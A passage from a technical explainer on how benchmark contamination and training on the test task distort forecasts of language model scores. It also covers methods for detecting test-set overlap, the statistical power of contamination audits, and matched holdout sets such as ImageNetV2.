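|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 6.00 | 2.00 | 0.83 |
| 0%, 5% and 15% of failures memorised | 0.25 | 6.76 | 2.05 | 0.88 |
| 15% in every model, floor fixed | 0.25 | 3.91 | 2.06 | 0.80 |
| 15% in every model, floor refitted | 0.36 | 6.00 | 2.00 | 0.85 |
| Largest model's loss 0.1 too low | 0.25 | 4.74 | 1.91 | 0.72 |

Three models are too few to estimate three parameters with any confidence. Including a very weak model helps, because a model that can't do the task at all should score 0.25 on four-option questions. If it scores 0.36, something other than skill is raising its score.

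If contamination lowers the measured loss of the fitted models and the next model by the same amount, the forecast does not change. For example, if all the losses are 0.1 too low, b moves from 2.0 to 1.9, the next model's measured loss is 1.7 instead of 1.8, and the forecast is still 0.83. But if the next model's developer has kept the validation text out of training, that model's measured loss is 1.8, and the shifted curve gives a forecast of 0.73.

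The same reasoning applies to forecasts from release date. Suppose clean scores rise by 8 points a year. A constant leak worth 5 points makes every forecast 5 points too high. A leak that grows by 2 points a year raises the fitted trend to 10 points a year, which adds another 6 points to the error of a three-year forecast. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes a test for this pattern that compares benchmarks with one another to look for score inflation after a benchmark's release.

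Contamination probably raises some models' scores more than others. Bordt and colleagues found that larger models tend to gain more from the same number of copies of a question, and a benchmark's questions have had more time to spread when developers collect training data for a newer model. Longer training runs have the opposite effect because they dilute the leaked questions, so a forecaster can't assume the direction of the bias.

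### What copies of a test set do to a loss curve

Schaeffer and colleagues measured how leaked copies of a test set change a fitted loss curve. They trained models from scratch using the architecture of Qwen 3, a family of open models, in five sizes from 34 million to 344 million parameters. The training text was educational web pages mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. Every model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so each copy of the test set replaced some web text. They trained a separate model for each combination of size and number of copies, whereas Bordt and colleagues put all their groups of questions into one run, which takes less compute but gives less control.

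MATH requires a model to write out a solution, whereas most earlier contamination experiments used classification or multiple-choice questions. Schaeffer and colleagues recorded the share of problems with a correct final answer and the loss on the reference solutions. They also found a bug in a widely used evaluation program, which marked only about 70% of the benchmark's own reference solutions correct. They worked with the program's developers to fix it in August 2025. If a forecaster combines MATH scores from before and after the fix, some of the apparent progress may come from the change in marking.

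With up to 10 copies in the training data, scores stayed close to those of the clean models. At around 100 copies they jumped to near the maximum. The loss responded much earlier. For each number of copies R, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted

L = E + C0 · C^(−α)

where C is training compute and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. All three fitted values depend on R. E fell from 3.594 with no copies to 0.0347 with 316. In nats per token, a loss of 3.594 corresponds to a typical probability of about 3% for each correct token, and a loss of 0.0347 to about 97%. C0 and α were larger at higher values of R, so the leak changed the shape of the curve as well as its floor.

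Almost all the models trained on even one copy had a loss below 3.594. If the clean curve holds at every scale, a clean model could not reach that level with any amount of compute. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that, in this sense, one copy can lower loss more than infinite compute can.

For a link function, the important range is 1 to 10 copies, where the loss has fallen but the score has hardly moved. This is the second case of the worked example, with a much larger shift. A forecaster who fits the link to clean models and applies it to a contaminated one will predict an improvement that doesn't happen. If the fit includes the contaminated model, the link will be too flat for clean models.

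The comparison with infinite compute holds only if the law can be extrapolated without limit, as Schaeffer and colleagues note. Their runs used roughly 10^17 to 10^19 FLOPs, and the clean curve was fitted to five models, none of which can do competition mathematics. A model that could do it would surely have a loss on the solutions well below 3.594, so this value is probably not the real limit of clean training. The experiment does show that one copy can move a small model off the clean curve by more than any plausible fitting error.

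Each curve's α reflects the share of training data taken up by test-set copies as well as model size, because both change along the curve. The MATH test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 316 copies make up about 65% of the smallest model's training data but about 6% of the largest model's.

### Reworded problems, fresh data and fine-tuning

The memorised solutions stopped helping when Schaeffer and colleagues either reworded the problems or kept the wording but changed the numbers and the answer. At every model size and number of copies, accuracy fell to between 0.00% and 0.04% (at most two of 5,000 problems), the same as for clean models.

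They then trained models on 2, 4, 8 and 16 times as much data, adding only fresh web text. More data lowered the test loss of models with few copies and raised it for models with many. The effect changed sign at 32 copies for the 34-million-parameter model and at 1 copy for the 93-million-parameter model. Within a contaminated family, a model trained for longer can therefore have a higher test loss than one trained for less time, because it has forgotten more of the test set. A forecaster who plots loss against compute might wrongly conclude that the extra training was wasted.

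Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems had a similar effect. It lowered the test loss of models that had seen fewer than 10 copies, made no difference at 10, and raised the loss of models that had seen more. On problems with altered numbers, fine-tuning lowered the loss in 14 of 17 conditions. So the contaminated models learned something general from the training problems, but they lost more by forgetting the test solutions.

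### The score also depends on how the model writes its answer

A model that has memorised a solution must reproduce it token by token. If its loss on token t is L_t, the probability of writing the whole solution when it samples from its own probabilities is

P = exp(−(L_1 + L_2 + … + L_T))

where T is the length of the solution. At a steady loss of 0.0347, a solution of 100 tokens comes out word for word about 3% of the time, and one of 400 tokens about once in a million attempts. But if the model always picks the most likely token, it can write both without a mistake. The setting that controls this is the sampling temperature, which is 0 when the model always picks the most likely token and 1 when it samples from its unaltered probabilities.

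In practice the loss falls as the solution goes on, because the text already written helps the model recall the rest. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted this fall with another power law. If some loss remains at every token, the chance of completing a solution shrinks exponentially with its length. If the loss falls slowly towards zero, the chance shrinks less quickly. If the loss falls towards zero fast enough, the chance levels off above zero as solutions get longer.

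Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1 cut scores by a factor of about 2 for models trained on up to 10 copies of the test set, and by a factor of up to 40 for heavily contaminated models. The largest model trained on 316 copies lost about 45% of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and nearly all of it on solutions of around 400 tokens. Combining scores measured at different temperatures can therefore change the curve fitted to the same contaminated models.

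These experiments cover one benchmark, one architecture and one source of web text, with a single model for each combination. Schaeffer and colleagues expect the thresholds to shift at larger scales, where contamination would interact with real reasoning ability. The numbers are therefore not suitable for correcting a large model's score.

### Training on the test task

A curve can bend even if no test item has leaked. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, all of them base models, which are models before any fine-tuning for chat or instructions. They divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. From about that time, developers' reports began to mention practices such as adding instructions and answers to the pretraining data, or choosing the data mixture by its effect on benchmark scores. They then fitted

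A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is accuracy, C is training compute and r is the score from guessing. The constant c sets the compute at which scores begin to rise above guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal compute. It came to about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The correction is to fine-tune every model on the same relevant data before testing it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned all 56 models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before testing them on MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems before testing them on GSM8K. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and the gap between them almost disappeared. In a second experiment using only the older models, they fine-tuned copies of the larger ones and compared them with the originals. This created gaps like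 those between old and new models, and fine-tuning both groups removed them.

| Size of the gap, in points | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| Newer and older models, all fine-tuned | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without fine-tuning | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same two groups, both fine-tuned further | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Memorised questions could also have produced the original gap, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed the format of the questions. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag normally test which answer the model finds most probable as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant advantage in this format, but they led by 12 and 11 points when the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as in MMLU. Removing the list of options from MMLU shrank the gap there to less than 1 point. This is good evidence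 that newer models were mainly better at answering multiple-choice questions. It doesn't rule out leaks, because the *Hubble* models had failed to use leaked answers when an item came in a new format.

For a forecaster, task training is a hidden variable. Suppose all the newer models in a fit had ten times the compute of the older ones. A forecaster who left out the θN term would attribute the 7 extra MMLU points to compute and add them again for the next tenfold increase. That would be right only if developers kept adding task training at the same rate, and a model can gain only so much from practising the format.

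### Rankings and rates of progress

Fine-tuning also changed comparisons between model families. Before fine-tuning, every Pythia model scored at chance on the two benchmarks, so a forecaster had no reason to expect a larger Pythia to do better. The Qwen 1.5 models scored higher than both Pythia and Llama 2 at any given amount of compute. After fine-tuning, the three families followed nearly the same curve. The apparent improvement since November 2023 in the best score for each amount of compute shrank to about a sixth of its size on MMLU and a fifth on GSM8K.

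Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended this to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuning each model on each benchmark's training set. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how well each pair of benchmarks agreed on the order of the models. After fine-tuning, the average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs.

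They also compared scores with perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. Across model families, the relation was weak when they tested the models as released, but after fine-tuning, models with lower perplexity also ranked higher on the benchmarks. Among base models, even perplexity measured before fine-tuning predicted scores after it. This matters for the link function because Ge and colleagues had found models with the same loss but different MMLU scores, and unequal practice with multiple-choice questions probably explains part of the difference.

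### Emergence at smaller scales

Researchers call an ability emergent if models score near chance up to some scale and then improve quickly. Below that scale, there is no trend to fit. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the older models at several points during fine-tuning and estimated where MMLU scores began to rise. They also fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of compute. In the table below, R² is the share of variation in accuracy that this line explains.

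| Fine-tuning examples | Compute at which scores begin to rise (FLOPs) | R² of the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10^21 | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10^20 | 0.95 |

After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, the rise on MMLU begins at about the scale of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, instead of one with 6.9 billion. GSM8K showed a similar pattern. So part of what looked like a sudden gain in knowledge came from larger models learning the question format without special practice. The sharp rise on MMLU remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues replaced accuracy with the Brier score, which depends on the probabilities a model assigns to the options. This counts against the common explanation that emergence appears because accuracy gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. Removing the list of options produced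 a smoother curve, which offers forecasters a remedy that takes less compute than fine-tuning.

### Where the correction falls short

The correction was less complete on five newer benchmarks, where Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reused the models they had already fine-tuned. The gap between old and new models disappeared on MuSR and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, it shrank by 40% and was no longer significant. But it shrank by only 19% on MMLU Pro and 33% on the hardest MATH problems, and remained significant on both.

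They suspect that the practice data didn't match these two benchmarks well enough. MMLU Pro questions have ten options, while most of the practice questions had four. When they cut MMLU Pro to four options, the remaining gap fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. The newer models may also really be somewhat better at these harder questions.

The maintainers of a public leaderboard chose GPQA and MuSR partly because contamination seemed unlikely, as access to GPQA is restricted and MuSR was new. Newer models still had an advantage on both, but it disappeared when all models had equal practice. Private or newly written questions protect against leaked answers, but they don't stop developers from training on the same kind of question.

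The choice of practice data can also change the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned a small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. This spread is nearly as large as the GSM8K gap the correction was meant to remove.

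Their alternative needs no separate training set. It uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The model first trains on a single problem with a known answer, then on the benchmark's questions without their answers, where it is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. Changing the first problem moved the MATH500 result by less than 1 point. Across the 7-billion-parameter models they tested, versions tuned for reasoning had a reported average lead of 27 points over their base model, but this lead almost vanished when all the models went through the procedure. Models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, kept an advantage.

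Because this method trains on the test questions, Wang and Heckel also ran it on half of MATH500 and tested the models on the other half. Accuracy was nearly the same on both halves. This suggests that the models did not just memorise individual questions, but the models in Spiesberger and colleagues' MuSR experiments would also have passed this check, even though their gains did not extend beyond the benchmark.

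### Potential or the model as released

One objection is that fine-tuning changes the models under study. A score after 600,000 practice problems measures what a model can do with that preparation, but users get the model as its developer released it. If a developer has trained a model to solve word problems, the ability is real, and the correction removes that model's advantage from the comparison by giving every model similar training.

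Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues answer that people rarely use base models without adapting them, so scores before adaptation are a poor guide to scores afterwards. This is convincing for base models but less so for the 36 chat and instruction-tuned models on which they repeated the experiment, since people do use those as released. Zhang and colleagues call what they measure "model potential" and concede that direct testing remains useful for judging whether a model is ready to deploy. They make the same distinction when describing LM-Harmony, their public leaderboard, and recommend its ranking to people who plan to fine-tune a model on their own data.

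The choice between corrected and uncorrected scores depends on what the forecaster wants to predict. Uncorrected scores are the right data for forecasting the MMLU score that a company will announce next year, along with a guess about how much more task training the company will do. Corrected scores are better for forecasting what someone could get out of a model by fine-tuning it, and they also give a cleaner estimate of what additional compute contributes.

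The corrected forecast is much harder to produce. Fine-tuning the 56 models took about 10,000 hours on H100 processors, while testing them took about 400 hours. The correction also requires enough practice data for the task and permission to fine-tune the models, which outsiders often lack for closed systems. It equalises how much the models have practised the task, but not their exposure to leaked test questions. The fine-tuning experiments on MATH suggest that further training can overwrite memorised solutions in very small models, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did not plant test questions in their models to see whether the advantage from a leak would survive the correction.

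## How can a forecaster check whether a test set overlaps with the training data?

Forecasters could correct for much of the error in a fitted curve if they knew how much of the test set each model was trained on. How much they can find out depends on their access. Developers can search the training data directly, and so can anyone else for the few models whose training data is public. When only a model's weights are public, outsiders can still compute the probability it assigns to each token of a text. With many commercial models, they can see only the text the model generates.

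### Searching the training data

The simplest search looks for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. For example, a program might flag any training text that has ten words in a row in common with a test item. This finds copies but not rewordings. Suppose a test item reads:

*A train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 12:15. How many minutes does the journey take?*

and a training text reads:

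*A coach sets off at twenty to ten in the morning and pulls in at a quarter past noon. For how long, in minutes, are its passengers on board?*

The answer to both is 155, but the two texts don't share even two consecutive words, so an n-gram search misses the match.

An embedding search turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning, and retrieves the nearest training texts for every test item. It would probably find the coach question, but it might also return a different problem, about a train that leaves at 9:40 and travels 150 kilometres at a given speed. A language model can then check whether each retrieved pair poses the same problem. Spiesberger and colleagues' judges also counted a training text as a duplicate if it supplied the insight needed to solve the test item. Such a judge should count the coach question as a duplicate and reject the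 one about speed.

A long and distinctive n-gram match proves that the wording was in the training data. Shorter matches can be false positives, because many exam questions share stock phrases, and the training data may contain an article quoted in a reading test but not the question about it. Whether two items count as a semantic match depends on the judge's accuracy and on how broadly the researchers define a duplicate. None of these matches proves that the overlap raised the model's score, since later training may have erased the item's effect.

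A search that finds no overlap rules it out only in the data searched, and only for the kind of match the search can find. Spiesberger and colleagues, for example, searched a random 1% sample of a corpus. A text that occurs ten times in the full corpus has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of that size.

Even a complete search for test items can miss other ways a model gets the answers. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) gives the example of a private genomics benchmark based on published case reports. The questions never leaked, but the model may have memorized the reports. A model can also find answers during the test if it can search the web or if the test environment contains files with the solution. This can happen in one run and not another, so Angulo and colleagues want evaluators to record whether it did with each score.

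### Tests that use token probabilities

Without the training data, a forecaster can test whether a model predicts the benchmark's text better than comparable text it hasn't seen. These are called membership tests. The simplest compares losses, but common phrases have a low loss whether or not the model has seen the passage. Min-K%, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses only the least likely tokens:

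Min-K% score = average of log p over the K% of tokens with the lowest probability

An unseen passage usually contains a few names, numbers or turns of phrase to which the model assigns very low probability. A memorised passage has fewer of these, so the average log-probability of its least likely tokens is closer to zero. Another test divides the model's loss on a passage by the passage's compressed size, which partly corrects for text that is easy to predict.

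In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) compared such tests on 11 base models with known training data. They report the AUC, which here is the chance that a test rates a randomly chosen seen dataset as more familiar than a randomly chosen unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5. The plain loss reached 0.59, Min-K% 0.60 and the compression variant 0.76. CoDeC, which measures how the probability of a text changes when another sample from the same dataset precedes it, reached 0.96. The extra sample usually improves the model's predictions on an unfamiliar dataset, but has little effect on a memorised one or even makes the predictions worse.

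Benchmarks are harder to check than large training corpora. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, applied three methods to 25 models, and only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct. Each method failed in its own way:

- **LLM Dataset Inference** combines several membership scores and tests whether a suspect set looks more familiar than a set the model has not seen. It gave 28 correct verdicts out of 32 when both sets came from the same part of a training corpus. But it also reported that OLMo 2 had trained on the training questions of MMLU and of DROP, a reading test, which was false for all three model sizes. Differences in style or difficulty between a benchmark's training and test questions may explain this.
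- **Post-Hoc Dataset Inference** uses a small language model to write the unseen comparison texts. With only 2,000 texts to learn from, its imitations were easy to tell from the originals, and 12 of 32 verdicts were correct. With far more text, 23 were.
- **CoDeC** could tell broad sources of data apart, but gave nearly the same score to the seen and unseen parts of one dataset.

A positive membership test shows only that the model finds one set of texts more predictable than another, possibly because the sets differ in topic, date or style. A forecaster can check for such differences by training a classifier to separate the two sets using only their text, not the model under test. When Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, took seen and unseen texts from different corpora, such a classifier separated them with an AUC of about 0.95. A membership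 test on those sets could score well without detecting any memorisation. When they split a single corpus at random, the classifier's AUC was between 0.48 and 0.54, close to the chance level of 0.5.

The order test, which Oren and colleagues introduced in 2024, doesn't need a comparison set. If a benchmark's items have no natural order, a model that has never seen the file has no reason to find the published order more likely than a random one. The tester computes the probability of all the items in the published order and in many shuffled orders:

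p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as likely as the published order) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If the model assigns the published order a higher probability than all of 199 shuffles, p is 1/200, or 0.005. This is strong evidence that the model trained on the file, or on a copy that kept its order. The test can give a false positive if the order carries information, for example because the items are sorted by topic or difficulty. To check for this, a forecaster can run the test on a model trained before the benchmark existed, which should show no preference for the published order. A negative result is only weak evidence against overlap, because the test can't detect items that reached the training data separately, in another order, or reworded.

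### Tests that use only outputs

Some benchmark authors put a long random string in their files and ask developers not to train on any page that contains it. A tester can give a model the first part of this string and ask for the rest. If 16 hexadecimal characters are missing, there are 16^16, or about 2 × 10^19, possible completions, so a model that gives the correct one has almost certainly trained on text containing the string. That text could be the benchmark, but it could also be a paper or filtering software that quotes the string.

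A model's failure to complete the marker is only weak evidence that the test set was absent from its training data. The model may have seen the marker too rarely to memorise it, or the developer may have removed the marker and kept the questions. The model may also have trained on copies that never had the marker. As *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out, new benchmarks soon spread to other repositories, discussion forums and derived datasets.

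Another approach is to compare scores on old and new questions. Suppose a model gets 80% of the questions published before its training data ended and 68% of those published later. The gap may exist because the old questions leaked or because the new ones are harder. An older model, whose training ended before either set appeared, can help separate these explanations. If it scores 55% on the old questions and 48% on the new ones, difficulty accounts for roughly 7 of the 12 points. This correction is rough, because the same difference in difficulty may lower a strong model's score and a weak model's score by different amounts. With 100 questions in each set, the 12-point gap alone has a standard error of about 6 points.

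Even a reliable gap between scores on old and new questions doesn't show that the model memorised individual questions, because its developer may have trained it on the older style of question. The lack of a gap doesn't rule out contamination either, because training on leaked MuSR stories raised scores on unseen stories as much as on the leaked ones. The comparison is better if the new questions are written to match the old ones in content and difficulty.

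Lau and colleagues adapted the idea behind CoDeC to work with outputs alone. At chosen positions in a text, they ask the model for the next token twice, once with only the preceding text and once with other documents from the same dataset in front. They then count how often the extra documents correct a wrong prediction and how often they spoil a right one:

contamination score = spoiled / (corrected + spoiled)

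In a patent text from Pythia-410M's training data, the extra documents corrected 2 predictions and spoiled 11, for a score of 0.85. In a patent text from 2025, they corrected 10 and spoiled 1, for a score of 0.09. Predictions change at only about a tenth of positions, so Lau and colleagues choose 16 positions per document where a change is likely. An audit of 100 documents takes at most 3,200 requests. On the 11 base models, the method's AUC was 0.95, compared with 0.56 to 0.73 for three other methods that use only outputs. The unseen texts were newer than the seen ones, so differences in content may explain part of this result.

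The method didn't give clear answers on five frontier models. Two Claude models mostly replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text, which made the audit unreliable. For Kimi-K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets that Lau and colleagues expected to be in the training data scored close to material from 2026. MMLU scored no higher than the recent material on any of the five, but this isn't evidence that the models never saw MMLU, because the method detects less in more capable models. If a model already predicts nearly every token correctly, the extra documents can change few of its predictions.

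### How small a leak can an audit detect?

An audit may find nothing because the benchmark is clean or because the audit was too weak. Shihab and colleagues calculate how large a leak must be before an audit can detect it. Suppose a share α of a benchmark's m items leaked, and a membership test gives each item a score. Let Δ be the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen items, and let σ be the standard deviation of the unseen items' scores. The test's efficacy is e = Δ/σ.

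The leak moves the benchmark's average score by αΔ, while chance moves it by about σ/√m. Measured in standard errors, the shift is therefore α × e × √m. To find the leak 80% of the time with a false-alarm rate of 5%, the shift must be about 2.486 standard errors, so

smallest detectable share ≈ 2.486 / (e × √m)

| Efficacy | 100 items | 500 items | 1,000 items | 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
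| 0.25 | 0.995 | 0.445 | 0.315 | 0.141 |
| 0.5 | 0.497 | 0.222 | 0.157 | 0.070 |
| 1.0 | 0.249 | 0.111 | 0.079 | 0.035 |

Shihab and colleagues measured a test efficacy of about 0.5 in small models that had trained four times on each question from a set taken from SQuAD, a reading test. With that efficacy and a benchmark of 500 questions, the smallest detectable share of leaked questions is 2.486/(0.5 × √500), or 22%. Because of the square root, detecting half that share takes four times as many questions. If a leak raises accuracy on each leaked question by 16 points, a 22% leak adds 3.5 points to the benchmark score, and the audit would still miss it one time in five.

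These figures assume that the auditor knows the average score on unseen items exactly. If the auditor has to estimate it from n₀ clean items, the effective number of items falls from m to 1/(1/m + 1/n₀). This is always less than n₀, so a large benchmark is of limited use to an auditor with few clean items. With 1,000 benchmark items and 250 clean items, the effective number is 200, and the smallest detectable share at an efficacy of 0.5 rises from 16% to 35%.

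A better test can't get around the limit entirely. Let ρ measure how far the model's responses to seen items differ from its responses to unseen ones, over everything the auditor can observe. The efficacy of any single score is at most ρ. Shihab and colleagues prove that, for every possible test,

false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − ½ × √((1 + α²ρ²)^m − 1)

If 5% of a 500-item benchmark has leaked and ρ = 0.5, the right-hand side is about 0.70, so no test with a 5% false-alarm rate can detect the leak more than about 35% of the time. The proof assumes that the leak doesn't change how the model responds to the other items. This assumption fails when training on the leaked items also improves the model's answers to the others.

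### Power-calibrated audits

In a power-calibrated audit, the auditor works out in advance the smallest leak the audit could detect. This requires control items that the model has certainly seen and others that it has certainly not seen. The auditor uses one part of the controls to choose a membership test and another to measure how well it works, then applies the test to the benchmark and to fresh clean items. The auditor must also check that a classifier can't separate the two kinds of control from their text alone, that scores on clean items are stable across training runs, and that several versions of one question count as a single item. If the audit finds nothing, the auditor reports the smallest leak it could have detected.

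Shihab and colleagues found that the formula above gives too few items when efficacy is high. They tried it on nine sets of controls that passed their checks, where it gave between 14 and 72 items. Those numbers should have given a detection rate of 80%, but the actual rates were between 1% and 74%. Simulating the whole test on the control items worked better. For eight of the nine sets, it gave enough items for detection rates of 79% to 92%, and for the ninth it gave no number. They also built a method that gives a guaranteed lower bound on the leaked share. They never certified a leak with it in their experiments, because certifying a leak of 10% to 20% would take thousands of items.

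Some kinds of leak are harder to detect than others. Shihab and colleagues continued training a 160-million-parameter model on text that included 200 SQuAD items, four times each, and compared it with the same model trained on clean text. The membership signal was 1.01 for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases, 0.44 for questions with shuffled words, and indistinguishable from zero for text containing only the answers. The comparison is approximate because only 138 items had usable paraphrases, but it suggests that a membership test can miss a leak of answers alone, even though Singh's experiments showed that such leaks can raise scores.

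All of these experiments used small open models. For a closed model, outsiders usually have no items that they know were in the training data, so they can't measure how much contamination a test detects or misses.

### Later training can hide a leak

Developers usually keep training a model after the stage at which a leak might occur. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on half of the questions from six benchmarks and then applied ten detection methods. Several methods could initially distinguish the seen questions from the unseen ones. After a further stage of training, the methods were much worse at telling the two halves apart, but the contaminated models kept most of their advantage. Their average lead over clean models fell from 8.8 to 5.0 points for a Qwen model and from 7.4 to 6.3 for a Llama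 model.

Most detectors also did little better than chance when test questions leaked into the very end of a reasoning model's training. The contaminated models had become more confident on unseen questions of the same kind too, so there was little difference between leaked and unseen questions to detect.

Lau and colleagues found that later training made little difference to their test. After fine-tuning, its AUC stayed the same or rose slightly for four of five models and fell from 0.91 to 0.86 for the fifth. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' result because the two studies tested different things. Lau and colleagues looked for whole datasets from pretraining and compared them with newer material. Wang and colleagues had the harder task of looking for questions leaked during fine-tuning and comparing them with others from the same benchmark. The type of later training also differed.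 A negative result from a membership test is therefore particularly weak evidence that a reasoning model with a secret training history was not trained on the test set.

### Forecasting with an unknown exposure

Angulo and colleagues say that "unknown" is often the truthful entry for contamination in closed models. A forecaster who leaves contamination out of the calculation in effect assumes that it is zero. It is better to choose a range for each model's contamination and repeat the forecast across that range.

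The three models from the earlier worked example had losses of 2.4, 2.2 and 2.0 and measured scores of 0.312, 0.452 and 0.681. Suppose the forecaster doesn't know what share m of its would-be failures each model has memorised. For any assumed m, the clean score is

s = (measured score − m) / (1 − m)

The forecaster refits the link using the clean scores and reads off the forecast at a loss of 1.8. To predict the next model's reported score, the forecaster then adds back the effect of memorisation. For the last column, the forecaster assumes that the next model has memorised the same share as the newest existing model.

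| Assumed memorised share in the three models | Forecast clean score | Forecast reported score |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, 0%, 0% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0%, 5%, 15% | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 0%, 10%, 30% | 0.72 | 0.81 |

All three rows fit the same published scores, but the forecast of skill varies by 16 points across them and the forecast of the reported score by about half as much. The unknown therefore matters more for forecasting what the next model can do than for forecasting its published result.

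A forecaster can base the range for m on what they know about leaks. If leaked questions are as hard as the others, m is the share of questions that leaked multiplied by the model's chance of getting a leaked question right when it would otherwise have failed. This means m can be 30% only if at least 30% of the questions leaked. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* cites a figure of over 16% of MMLU for Llama 2, so a range that stops at a few per cent would be hard to defend for an old public benchmark. Searching an open model's training data gives another reference point, though a closed model's developer may have filtered its data more or less carefully.

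When an audit finds no leak, how far that narrows the range of plausible leak sizes depends on the audit's statistical power. If the audit could detect a leak of 22%, a negative result is a reason to give less weight to larger leaks, but it hardly affects the weight on a leak of 10%. The forecaster should also vary the assumed exposure separately for each model, because leaks that differ between models distort the curve more than leaks they all share.

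## How can new test questions match an old benchmark without repeating it?

Forecasters who can't find out what a model was trained on can test it on questions that can't have been in its training data. A matched holdout is a new set of questions made to resemble an existing benchmark in content and difficulty. A lower score on the holdout than on the original benchmark may only mean that the new questions are harder, and most of the work in building a holdout goes into ruling that out.

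The best holdout would be a random sample of the original items that was never published, but most benchmark authors publish everything, as Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) note in *Benchmark Inflation*. That leaves five substitutes: creating new items by the benchmark's original method, using items that appeared after a model's training data ended, generating variants from templates, keeping items private, and using a different benchmark of the same skill. With any of these, the new items may be harder or easier than the old ones, a problem illustrated by an older case from image recognition.

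### ImageNetV2

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. By 2019, researchers had spent almost ten years improving image classifiers against the same validation images, so the models might have adapted to those images in particular. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by following the original method to build a second set of 10,000 images, now called ImageNetV2. They collected photographs from Flickr, the original source, uploaded in about the same years as the first set. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick out the images that showed a given category, using instructions that closely followed the original ones.

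Every model did worse on the new images, by about 11 to 14 points. Recht and colleagues split such a drop into three parts:

old accuracy − new accuracy = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

The adaptivity gap is the part of the old score that comes from tuning models to the old images. The distribution gap is the difference in difficulty between the old and new kinds of image. Sampling error depends on which images happened to enter the new set, and with 10,000 images it is at most about 1 point.

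The newest models lost slightly less accuracy on the new images than older models did. If tuning against the old images had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because developers had tuned them for longest. Accuracy on the new images was close to 1.11 times accuracy on the old ones, minus 20.2 points, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably harder.

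They also showed how easily this can happen. For each image, they recorded the selection frequency, the share of workers who said it showed the category. They then built three test sets from the same pool of candidates, using a different selection rule for each.

| Selection rule | Average selection frequency | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same spread of frequencies as ImageNet | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
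| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Ten most-selected images in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The researchers checked the labels in all three sets by hand, yet average accuracy varied by 14 points across them. Depending on which rule they used, they could have reported a large loss, a small loss or a gain. Only the first rule tried to match ImageNet, and it produced the largest drop. ImageNet's images had an average frequency of 0.71.

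### Noise in the matching

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of that drop to the matching. Only about ten workers had rated each image, so the measured selection frequencies were noisy. ImageNet's creators had already filtered out unclear photographs, while the new pool from Flickr still contained many. A Flickr photograph with a measured frequency of 0.8 was therefore more likely to have reached that figure by chance than an ImageNet photograph with the same frequency.

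Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching coins. Suppose one pile has only two-headed coins and another has only fair ones, and someone flips every coin ten times. About one fair coin in 1,024 will come up heads every time and look like a match for the first pile. More flips would probably show that the coin is fair, but the ten recorded flips can't distinguish it from a two-headed one.

In their simple model of the process, the share of the matched set that really resembles the benchmark is

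share = n / (n + α + β)

where n is the number of raters per item, and α and β describe how ratings vary in the candidate pool. The rest of the matched set resembles the unfiltered pool. The same reasoning applies to written questions if n people attempt each one. Take α = β = 2, which corresponds in their model to a pool where people solve 50% of the questions on average and a benchmark where they solve 60%.

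| People per question | Share that resembles the benchmark | True solve rate of the matched set |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56% | 55.6% |
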